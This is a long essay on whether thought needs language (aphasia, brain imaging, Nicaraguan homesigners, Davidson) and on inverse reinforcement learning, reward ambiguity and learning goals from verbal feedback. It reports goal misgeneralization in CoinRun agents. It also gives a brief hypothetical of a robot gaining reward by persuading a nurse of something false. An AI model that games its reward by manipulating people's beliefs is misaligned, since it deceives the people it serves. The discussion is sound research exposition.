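Brain imaging can show whether healthy people use their language areas when they reason. Researchers locate these areas in each volunteer by comparing brain activity during reading or listening with activity during a similar task without language. They then record activity in those areas while the volunteer does another task.

According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the brain's language areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's mental states. These areas respond to the meanings of words as well as to grammar, so they should be active if people are reasoning in inner speech. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no kind of thought tested so far requires language, though they allow that some other kind might.

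The language areas are active in some nonverbal tasks. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that they are active when people think about events without words. It also tested two of the men from the arithmetic study, whose injuries had destroyed much of the language network, and concluded that the task does not depend on that network. So activity in the language areas on a brain scan does not prove that a task needs them, and researchers also have to test patients with damage to those areas.

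In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Language may well create some thoughts, since it is hard to see how anyone would come to think that inflation lags behind interest rates without words for them. But Watumull's claim does not explain how PH worked out what other people falsely believed.

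These results count against the idea that people think in English or Spanish, but not against Jerry Fodor's idea that people think in an inner code. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that they support Fodor's idea, since something must carry the thoughts of a person who has lost public language. Varley and colleagues also leave open the possibility of an inner code. They suggest that language and arithmetic might share one mechanism for handling structure, and that the men's injuries cut language off from it but left digits connected to it. If so, these men still had a working system with something like grammar, although they could no longer use it to speak.

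### Acquiring a thought and keeping it

Davidson could accept everything in the last two sections. The patients had all spoken for decades before they fell ill, so they could have learned what a mistake is by talking with other people and kept that understanding when they lost their speech. His argument requires a thinker to have communicated with someone in the past, even if they no longer can. The same reply applies to the brain-imaging volunteers, who could all speak.

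This reply relies on a real difference between needing language to acquire a capacity and needing it to keep one. Varley and colleagues draw the same distinction for arithmetic, where they think number words may help children learn what numbers are, although adults can later calculate without them. Something similar may be true of understanding false beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children who learned language late were also late to understand false beliefs, and that their scores depended partly on how well they understood clauses like "that the marble is in the basket". Children may need such clauses to learn about false beliefs, but PH shows that an adult who has already learned can reason about false beliefs with very little grasp of the clauses.

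However, if a belief can outlast the believer's language, as the reply implies, something other than language must maintain its content. Davidson would then have to explain why only language could have given the belief that content.

Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children of hearing parents who spend years with little or no exposure to language. Some aspects of their reasoning develop late, but they can still learn mathematics, work out chains of causes and build rich knowledge of the world. This is evidence that people can acquire many kinds of thought without language, although other evidence suggests that they may need language to understand false beliefs.

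### New words for thinking and knowing

Deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when a newly expanded school in Managua brought many deaf children together. The children created Nicaraguan Sign Language, and younger pupils who arrived later made it much richer. The first pupils grew up using an early version with few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

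Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested signers from both groups twice, two years apart. They showed the signers short videos to see how often they used signs for mental states, and gave them a picture story much like the one about Sally and Anne. According to Scientific American, participants answered by choosing between two pictures of how the story ends.

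At first the older signers used few signs for mental states and did poorly on the story, while the younger signers used more of these signs and did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more signs for mental states, and their scores on the story improved. The older signers were already adults with many years of social experience when they did poorly, so neither growing up nor watching other people had been enough for them to do well on the story.

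Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, calls this a conclusive demonstration that language causes people to understand false beliefs. It is good evidence because the same people changed on both measures, but it is not conclusive. The older signers had been mixing with younger ones, and these conversations may have given them practice in thinking about mistakes as well as teaching them signs for mistakes. Tager-Flusberg asks whether the adults already had some understanding that the story failed to detect, and suggests tracking their eyes. This might not answer the question, since eye tracking has proved unreliable with infants.

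Studies of deaf children elsewhere partly support the same conclusion. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared deaf children of deaf parents, who had signed from birth, with deaf children of hearing parents, who had learned to sign late. The late signers did worse on tests that used pictures of thoughts and very little language, even after the researchers allowed for differences in grammar. This suggests that early conversation matters in its own right. The findings for adults are less consistent. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study of young deaf adults in which the age of learning to sign did not predict scores, though few participants had signed from birth.

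### Fake cookies and a key in a matchbox

Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined the signing community. They communicate with hearing relatives through gestures they invented themselves, called homesign, which the relatives only partly share. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four of these homesigners, aged 26 to 35, and compared them with six of the first signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling.

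The tests needed almost no language because each participant first made the mistake himself. He saw plates of one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four, and found that those cookies were fake. Then someone who had seen none of this came in, and the participant earned a little money if he correctly predicted which plate the newcomer would choose. The second test worked in the same way with a matchbox that contained a key. The participant had to predict whether the newcomer would match the box with something to light or something to unlock.

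| Group | Predicted the cookie mistake | Predicted the matchbox mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and pair the matchbox with a lock, as though he knew what they knew, so they were not guessing. They had no general difficulty with other points of view, since as a group they did about as well as the others at saying how an object looked from the experimenter's side of the table. They also had no trouble with a record that had gone out of date. When the experimenter photographed a toy duck and then replaced it with a truck, all four knew that the photograph would show the duck.

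However, four people is a very small sample. Half of the participants in the other two groups passed the cookie test. If homesigners were just as likely to pass, all four would still fail about one time in sixteen. For the matchbox test, the same calculation gives about one time in four.

Gagne and Coppola also mention that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, and may come to assume hearing people know more than they do. A homesigner who thought the newcomer somehow knew about the cookies would expect him to choose the plate of two. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the homesigners saw the newcomer fall for one trick and still did not expect him to fall for the other.

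The Spanish speakers' results raise a more serious problem, because half of them failed the cookie test despite having spoken a full language all their lives. These adults very likely knew that people can be wrong. They may have failed because they had no schooling or, as Gagne and Coppola suggest, because they spend most of their time with familiar people in familiar places. Homesigners live in much the same way, so they might also fail while knowing that people can be wrong. Gagne and Coppola add that five of their six signers had taken the same tests ten years earlier and had not improved, so the gains on the picture story did not carry over to every test of false belief.

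### What the homesigners mean for Davidson

If the homesigners' failures show that they do not understand that beliefs can be false, the failures seem to support step 4 of Davidson's argument, the claim that only speakers can understand this. But they are also a serious problem for step 2, the claim that every believer has the concept of belief. Homesigners work and have friends, and they clearly have beliefs about cookies. When they found that the four cookies were fake, all of them switched to the plate of two. Gagne and Coppola take this to show that they understood their earlier belief was false, but it shows only that they changed their minds, which is all that Davidson's critics think a believer has to be able to do.

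Davidson could say that homesign is a language, since it has some grammar and relatives can interpret much of it. The homesigners would then not be counterexamples to the claim that only speakers have beliefs, but they would still be believers who lack the concept of belief, which counts against step 2. He could instead say that the tests are too hard and that homesigners do understand error. The results would then not count against step 2, but they would no longer be evidence for step 4.

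### Knowing what somebody without language thinks

Even if people can acquire and keep thoughts without language, others may need language to find out exactly what those thoughts are. This is Davidson's modest claim about evidence, and it affects the two groups differently. When a man with aphasia writes "6" after 36 ÷ (3 × 2), there is little doubt about what he thinks, because digits, like words, are public symbols. People also remember what he used to say. If Oedipus had lost his speech the day before his wedding, anyone who had heard him explain why he left home would still have known that he did not want to marry his mother.

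A homesigner has no such past for anyone to draw on. When he gives up the plate of four cookies, he may think that the cookies are fake, that they have gone hard, or that the experimenter has spoiled them. A relative who knows his gestures well might be able to tell from them which he thinks. A stranger could offer him a plate of real but stale cookies and see whether he treats them the same way.

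## Goals that demonstrations cannot tell apart

A stranger who wants to find out what a homesigner thinks can change the situation by offering him stale cookies. Engineers have a similar problem when they want a machine to learn what a person wants by watching her.

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries out actions and learns to choose the ones that lead to a high total reward. Its engineers have to supply the reward function, the rule that gives each outcome a number. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It is much harder for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers instead collect demonstrations of a person doing the task and infer a reward function that would explain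 them.

Rawat and Rust describe a project that applied the method to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 percent on the project's measure of quality. But a reward function can predict what people do on familiar roads even if it isn't the one they act on.

### From demonstrations to a goal

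The Bayesian version of the method has five steps.

1. The engineer describes the environment, which consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, and where each action leads. A state is a complete description of a situation, such as the positions of a player, a coin and all the walls in a game.
2. She lists candidate reward functions and gives each one a starting probability.
3. She adopts a model of the demonstrator, which gives the probability of each action if a particular candidate is correct.
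4. She collects demonstrations and works out how probable they are under each candidate.
5. She multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the result of step 4 and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes's rule.

The usual model in step 3 makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward under candidate R that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for slightly less, as set by the discount factor. The sum runs over all the actions b she could take. The number σ measures how erratic she is, and not knowing it adds to the engineer's uncertainty about her goal. When σ is 1 and one of two actions is worth 2.2 more than the other, she takes the better one about 90 percent of the time.

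Economists use a closely related formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in these models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look erratic only because the observer cannot see all their reasons.

### A coin at the right-hand end

Suppose a person plays a video game in which a figure starts at the left of each level and can pick up a coin. In every demonstration, the coin is at the right-hand end, and she moves the figure there and gets the coin. The engineer considers two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "go right", and initially gives each a probability of 0.5.

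Both candidates give each demonstration the same likelihood, say 0.8. If the odds start at 50:50, then after one demonstration they are 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.8, which is still 50:50. A thousand demonstrations multiply both sides by 0.8 a thousand times, so the odds stay the same. If the engineer had favored one candidate at the start, she would still favor it just as much.

Now suppose one level has the coin on the left, and the player turns back to fetch it. If "get the coin" gives this a likelihood of 0.9 and "go right" gives it 0.1, the probability of "get the coin" rises to

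(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second level of this kind raises the probability to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. Moving the coin serves the same purpose as swapping the dog's cups in a crossed trial.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ambiguity in agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, a game like the one above, the agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The reward function was therefore correct, but the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so going right earned just as much. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

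Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Failures of this kind are easy to miss. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right got 59 percent of the coins in test levels. A baseline agent got 56 percent, and the difference may only reflect better dodging of monsters and lava, so the first agent's score may not show even partial success. Another agent in the paper kept learning in the test levels, without any information about rewards there, and did go back for coins.

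The coin in the original experiment lay next to a wall, so an agent that seems to have learned "go right" could also have learned "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going all 114 times that it reached it. "Go right" therefore describes its actions better. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which fits "reach the wall" better. If different parts of a system fit different goals, there may be no single goal for an observer to discover.

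### What one environment leaves open

The coin is an easy case because someone has thought of both candidate goals. The general question is which reward functions would fit a person's behavior perfectly, no matter how long we watched her in one environment.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell answered this for a demonstrator who always acts optimally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the answer, a reward function R fits her behavior if and only if, for every action a,

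(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π is a table of where her usual behavior leads from each state, and P_a is the corresponding table for someone who always takes action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total reward she can expect from each state onward. The inequality therefore means she would never gain by taking action a once and then returning to her usual behavior.

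Many reward functions satisfy this condition. One is R = 0, which makes all actions equally good, so nothing she does can be evidence against it.

If we model the player's choices as erratic, we can rule out R = 0, because a player who cared about nothing would go left as often as right. Many other reward functions remain possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes them exactly for one such model. Suppose a game has 10 states and 3 actions. A reward function that gives a number to each action in each state has 30 unknowns. If we watch for long enough, we can learn how often the player takes each action in each state. But the three frequencies in a state must sum to 1, so we learn only 20 independent numbers, and 10 unknowns remain free.

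Cao and colleagues show that these 10 numbers can be anything. We can choose any value v(s) for being in each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the behavior we saw:

R(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s, and the sum is the average value of the states to which the action leads.

If we set every v to 0, the formula describes a player who cares only about the moves themselves. Suppose she presses the right-hand button 90 percent of the time and σ is 1. Pressing it is then worth log 0.9, or about −0.1, and pressing the left-hand button is worth log 0.1, or about −2.3. She prefers one button to the other and has no interest in coins or the end of the level. She plays the same way as someone who wants the coin, but if we reversed the controls, she would keep pressing the same button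 and walk away from the coin.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a person's goals. Surprisingly, people who make mistakes can reveal more than people who don't. Someone who compares two pieces of behavior without error shows only which she prefers. If she errs more often when the two are close in value, the frequency of her errors also shows how strongly she prefers it. This inference depends heavily on having the right model of her errors.

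The remaining ambiguity is usually harmless if an engineer only wants a machine to do a task well in the environment where people demonstrated it, but it can matter a great deal in other environments. Suppose a jump ends in a soft landing half the time and a hard landing half the time. A reward of 5 for either landing averages 5, and so does a reward of 1,000 for a hard landing and −990 for a soft one. No demonstrations in this environment could distinguish these rewards. In another environment, where nine landings in ten are hard, the first reward still averages 5, but the second averages 801.

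Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action in the new environment leads to different states, or to the same states with different probabilities, the average reward the machine has learned for that action could be any number. They assume that the reward can depend on the starting state, the action and the state that follows.

These limits remain in work from 2026, which extends them to more settings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behavior, no estimation method can distinguish them from that behavior alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for environments with a continuous range of states. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that recovering the exact reward functions can also be impossible in games, and instead looks for ones that lead to roughly the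 same strategic behavior.

### What other environments add

Amin and Singh are more hopeful because they let the experimenter change the environment. They point out that some reward functions differ only in their units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so there is no need to choose between them. An experiment can distinguish any two reward functions that would lead to different choices in some environment.

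In one example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. By adding walls, the experimenter can find out that the agent also values y, and that it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

They also give a general procedure for an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed list of states. With 16 states, it would work roughly as follows.

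1. She pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in the state where it is or move to the other one in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so four rounds find the best and another four find the worst.
2. In each remaining state, she lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best state, then staying is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven rounds of adjusting the odds fix this number to within 0.01 for every state at once.

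About 15 environments are therefore enough to recover the whole reward function, apart from the units, without any speech. The procedure shows how much the agent values each state on the experimenter's list, but not how the agent thinks of that state. It therefore does not refute claim (a), that without speech we cannot tell which fine-grained attitude a creature has. The procedure also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and knows how each environment works, and it takes the list of states for granted, just as decision theory takes the list of options for granted.

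Nobody can rebuild a real person's surroundings at will, but smaller changes also help to identify the person's goals. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test of whether environments differ enough, and describes cases in which a machine can act well in a new environment even though several reward functions still fit the observed behaviour.

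Two demonstrators in one environment can be enough to identify a reward function if they share it but discount the future differently, and if the engineer knows their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two demonstrators whose discount factors were unknown. Whatever discount factors the researchers assumed, some reward function fitted the demonstrators' behavior, but about 40 percent of these functions generalized badly to new tasks.

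Researchers can also assume that only states matter to the person, which rules out the player who just likes pressing a button. Rawat and Rust describe a test of this approach with simulated four-legged "ants" that lost the use of two legs. An ant that had learned to imitate the demonstrations failed completely. Another, whose learned reward function did not depend on how its legs had worked, developed a new way of crawling.

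In a 2026 study of people who read fiction in installments, researchers assumed that giving up a story is worth zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to the next one. The assumption is reasonable, but Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still give false predictions about a new situation.

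### The patient in bed 4

Suppose a robot learns to help on a hospital ward by watching a nurse. The nurse goes straight to Ms. Lee, who is the sickest patient on the ward. She may have gone there because the patient is Ms. Lee or because the patient is the sickest.

When the coin lies on the left, getting the coin and going right are different outcomes. But on the ward that afternoon, helping Ms. Lee, in bed 4, is the same outcome as helping the sickest patient, because she is the sickest. The nurse might still have acted differently if she had believed something else. Suppose the patients were exactly the same, but her chart had wrongly listed Mr. Ortiz, in bed 2, as the sickest. She would have gone to bed 2 if she wanted to help the sickest patient, but still to bed 4 if she wanted to help Ms. Lee.

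The robot could also wait for a day when Mr. Ortiz really is sicker, so these two goals can be distinguished by changes in the world as well as by changes in the nurse's beliefs alone. Other goals can be distinguished only by changes in beliefs. Suppose the nurse had a school friend called Dot and does not realize that Ms. Lee is Dot. The table shows the reward each of three goals would give to four possible outcomes.

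| Outcome | Help Ms. Lee | Help Dot | Help the sickest patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse helps Ms. Lee, who is the sickest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The nurse helps Ms. Lee, but Mr. Ortiz is sicker | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The nurse helps Mr. Ortiz, who is the sickest | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The nurse helps Mr. Ortiz, but Ms. Lee is sicker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for Ms. Lee and Dot agree in every row, and would agree in any row we added, because Ms. Lee and Dot are the same woman. A reward function over states of the world gives each state one number, so "help Ms. Lee" and "help Dot" are the same reward function. Yet the nurse might rush over if she heard that Dot was in bed 4, but finish her coffee if she heard that Ms. Lee was.

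Likewise, no reward function of this kind can represent Oedipus as wanting to marry Jocasta but not his mother. Amin and Singh say that reward functions are not really different if they lead to the same behavior in every environment. This is right for an agent that knows which state it is in and what its actions will bring about, but Oedipus and the nurse lack this knowledge.

One way to represent the difference is to include the nurse's beliefs in the description of a state. A reward function could then give a higher number to states in which she believes she is helping Dot. But she wants to actually help Dot, and a robot with this reward function could get a high reward by persuading her that a stranger was Dot.

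A better solution is to keep a single reward for helping that woman and explain the nurse's behavior by her ignorance of who is in bed 4. This transparent way of reporting what she wants is often good enough. But the engineer then needs a model of the ward as the nurse imagines it, in which Dot and Ms. Lee are different people. No state of the real ward matches that model, so the engineer has to infer both the model and the nurse's goals from her behavior.

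Inferring beliefs and rewards together is hard even without mistaken identities. In the game with 10 states and 3 actions, a player may have a belief about where each action leads from each state. Each of these 30 beliefs is a set of 10 probabilities that sum to 1, so they add 270 unknowns, and we still have only 20 numbers from watching her play. As Rawat and Rust explain, researchers commonly avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Sometimes they can instead assume what people want and infer their beliefs. A 2025 study of professional tennis players assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred what they believed about their chances when they served in different directions. The observer of the woman with the umbrella could likewise assume either her beliefs or her desires and infer the other.

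### Where the difference matters in practice

The description a person had in mind often makes no difference. If the nurse is well informed and the robot only has to fetch what she needs at bed 4, the robot can do this equally well whether she thinks of the patient as Ms. Lee or as Dot.

This ambiguity matters more when people act on false beliefs. Suppose a driver takes a scenic road because she does not know it is jammed. A system that assumes she knew will infer that she minds traffic less than she does, or likes scenery more, and may send her into the next jam. Data from millions of trips would not correct this error if drivers kept making the same mistake.

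The difference also matters when a machine knows something that the person does not. Suppose the robot learns from the hospital's records that Ms. Lee went to the nurse's school and that her friends there called her Dot. If the robot's only account of what the nurse wants is a reward function over states of the ward, it doesn't indicate that the nurse would want to hear this. Similarly, a matchmaking system that learned what Oedipus wanted from his courtship of Jocasta would have arranged the wedding even if it had access to palace records showing that she was his mother.

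## What verbal feedback adds to demonstrations

The hospital robot saw the nurse go straight to Ms. Lee in bed 4, but could not tell whether the nurse wanted to help Ms. Lee in particular or whoever was sickest. Suppose the nurse says on her way, "I'm starting with bed 4 because she is the sickest." The robot can use this sentence as verbal feedback, meaning any instruction, correction, description or answer in words that a learning system takes as evidence of what a person wants.

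### A second likelihood

The Bayesian method multiplies the starting probability of each candidate goal R by the probability of the demonstrations if R is correct. Words add another factor:

P(R | demonstrations, words) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(words | R, demonstrations)

The last factor is the probability that the nurse would say this, given what she did, if R were her goal. Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

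| | Help Ms. Lee | Help the sickest patient |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of going to bed 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of saying "because she is the sickest" | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Resulting probability | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The probability is only 0.3 because even a nurse who wants to help the sickest patient could say many other things, but only the ratio of 30 to 1 matters. Watching the nurse on a thousand more afternoons when Ms. Lee was the sickest would have left the robot at 50:50. One sentence from the nurse nearly settles the question because it names the feature of the situation that mattered to her.

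The robot should not replace 0.01 with 0, because it may have misheard, or the nurse may have given the reason that sounded most professional. A probability of 0 would rule out "help Ms. Lee" no matter what the nurse did later.

The second likelihood does not help with Dot. Ms. Lee, in bed 4, is the nurse's school friend Dot, but the nurse has not recognized her. Suppose the nurse says at lunch that she would drop everything to see Dot again. "Help Ms. Lee" and "help Dot" are the same reward function, so they give this remark the same probability. Only a robot that also modeled the nurse's beliefs about who is who could work out that she wants to see Dot, does not know that Dot is in bed 4, and would like somebody to tell her. Words provide the evidence for fine-grained attributions, but a system that stores what it learns as a reward function over states of the ward discards that evidence.

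### Praise, orders and descriptions

Some remarks don't name a feature. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect colored shapes. Only the other player, the teacher, could see how many points each shape was worth, and the teacher could send the learner any messages after each round. Teachers praised or criticized what the learner had done in 63 percent of rounds ("Good job"), described the shapes in 34 percent ("The light-blue squares are high valued"), and said what the learner should have done in 6 percent ("Top left would have been better").

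Sumers and colleagues then built artificial learners that treat each message as a noisy measurement:

sentiment = f · w + noise

Here w lists how much the teacher values each feature, and f marks which features the message is about. For a description, f contains only the features the teacher named, while for "Good job" it contains everything the learner has just collected. Praise is therefore as ambiguous as a demonstration. If the nurse said "Well done" after the robot went to bed 4, the robot still would not know whether she was pleased because it had helped Ms. Lee or because it had helped the sickest patient.

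When paired with new human teachers, the simplest of these learners averaged 34.7 percent of the highest possible score over ten rounds. Another averaged 42.8 percent by making two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a bare mention like "pink circles" as approval, and it treated unmentioned features as unimportant. Human learners averaged 44.3 percent, but unlike the artificial learners, they saw their scores. When Sumers and colleagues gave the better artificial learner only one kind of message from their collection, it scored 58.2 percent with descriptions, 50.4 percent with praise and criticism, and 31.7 percent with statements of what the learner should have done.

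### Showing against telling

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) directly compares words with demonstrations in a similar game. Some teachers sent messages, and others played the round again while the learner watched. Pink circles were worth the most for half the players, and yellow circles for the other half. A learner who sees the teacher collect a pink circle cannot tell whether it was valuable because of its color, its shape, or both.

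Sumers and colleagues also varied what the teachers could see. Half saw the shapes and colors on the learner's screen, and half saw only what each object was worth.

| | Average score with messages | Average score with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees shapes and colors | 100 | 98 |
| Teacher sees only values | 59 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages barely helped when the teacher had no words for what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher had those words, because a teacher can collect a valuable object without knowing what it looks like to the learner.

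Learners taught by demonstration and learners taught in words formed different ideas, even where their scores were almost equal. Those who watched demonstrations tended to favor circles of any color. Only learners whose teachers could describe the shapes and colors gave pink circles about the right weight. They had learned a finer distinction, though it earned them hardly any extra points in this game.

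Language has a larger advantage over demonstrations when the rule is more complex. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) gave 208 pairs rules ranging from a single feature, such as all the blue shapes, to combinations like filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones. Learners who received messages identified the good objects more accurately than those who watched demonstrations, and their lead was larger for more complex rules. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule simpler than the true one. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the shapes and colors from the teachers again made messages much less effective but did not harm teaching by demonstration. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulated agents, which did better with demonstrations on easy tasks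 and with language on hard ones.

About three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest possible score, so most teachers made no special effort to be clear. But people can use demonstrations to communicate. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing somebody how to do it. Those showing it returned to an earlier location 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those only doing it. A robot that assumed the person wanted every step for its own sake would infer that she liked retracing her path.

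### Using each to interpret the other

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines demonstrations with verbal instructions to train a robot. The robot carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each moment of the scene. Someone guides the arm around the laptop and says, "Stay away from the laptop." A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers matter to that instruction, and training penalizes the learned reward function if its output changes when one of the other numbers changes. This method did up to 15 percent better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

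Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the numbers marked as irrelevant. This worked well when the marks were perfect but badly when they came from the language model, which sometimes marked the wrong numbers. Deleting a number is like giving a goal a probability of 0, because later demonstrations can't restore either one.

Sometimes a person giving a demonstration says only "Stay away." If the path curves around several objects, neither the words nor the path shows which of them mattered. Hwang and colleagues had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and suggest what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 percent of the time, in a test with only six simulated preferences.

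*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) separates the roles of language and demonstrations more strictly. A spoken correction determines which features the robot considers, and demonstrations determine their weights. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronics, and drop a feature that no longer matters, such as a bowl. The broadening is often useful. On a scale from 0 (worst possible behavior) to 1 (best), a rival method that can only add features scored 1.00 when the robot just needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an old one. However, the user mentioned only the laptop. The language model added other electronics based on what people generally care about, and this user might not mind coffee on a cheap calculator.

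### Systems that ask

A robot that is unsure could ask the nurse a question. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next, assuming that people keep steady whatever they care about. It names those features in words and asks for demonstrations that deal with them. Asking this way recovers people's goals better than random requests do. But it would probably not help with the coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level, because the player reaches both the coin and the end every time, so neither feature varies.

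*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used no demonstrations. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept, then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. Questioning led to better final predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and did better in 7 of 10 when Li and colleagues also counted how quickly the predictions improved. The advantage was modest, but people generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less.

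One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". He had probably not thought of universities. A question about a particular case can remind people of exceptions they leave out when they state a rule, much as moving the coin reveals something that ordinary demonstrations do not.

### What the nurse means by "sickest"

All these systems rely on someone or something to interpret the words. When the nurse says "sickest", she might mean the patient most likely to die that night, the one in most pain, or the one with the highest score on the ward's chart. Suppose the chart gives Mr. Ortiz the highest score, and she still says that Ms. Lee is the sickest. She may have misread the chart, or she may mean something by "sickest" other than what the chart measures. The rabbit sentence raised the same problem. Davidson writes in *Problems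 of Rationality* (2004) that "sentence held true plus interpretation equals belief". The robot has the sentence, and has to work out what the nurse means and what she believes together.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by having a language model read the sentence as most English speakers would mean it. This is a sensible starting point for a nurse who speaks ordinary English. It goes wrong when a person or a hospital ward uses a word in its own way, and the robot then needs more evidence, including what the nurse does. If she regularly goes first to patients in pain whose scores are low, that helps show both what she means by "sickest" and what she wants.

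A system can also test its interpretation of a person's words before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that does this. In a movie recommendation task, the method succeeded within 20 attempts 73 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the best rival method.

### Choices between texts

Developers of language models commonly use a kind of feedback that lies between showing and telling. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward function r to many such choices, usually by assuming that

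P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and then train the language model to write responses with high rewards. The formula is the earlier model of an erratic demonstrator, applied to a choice between two responses.

The options are written in words, but the rater only chooses between them, and Hwang and colleagues point out that such a choice carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a rater compares two answers about treating a fever and picks the first. She may have picked it because it is more accurate, more polite or longer, or because she misread the second. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so the developers have to assume that she understood the texts as they do, and they need other comparisons to find out which property she preferred.

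More comparisons often help, as crossed trials do with a dog. If raters also see long answers that are wrong and short ones that are right, their choices can separate accuracy from length. Their choices can separate accuracy from what looks accurate to them only if some raters can tell the difference.

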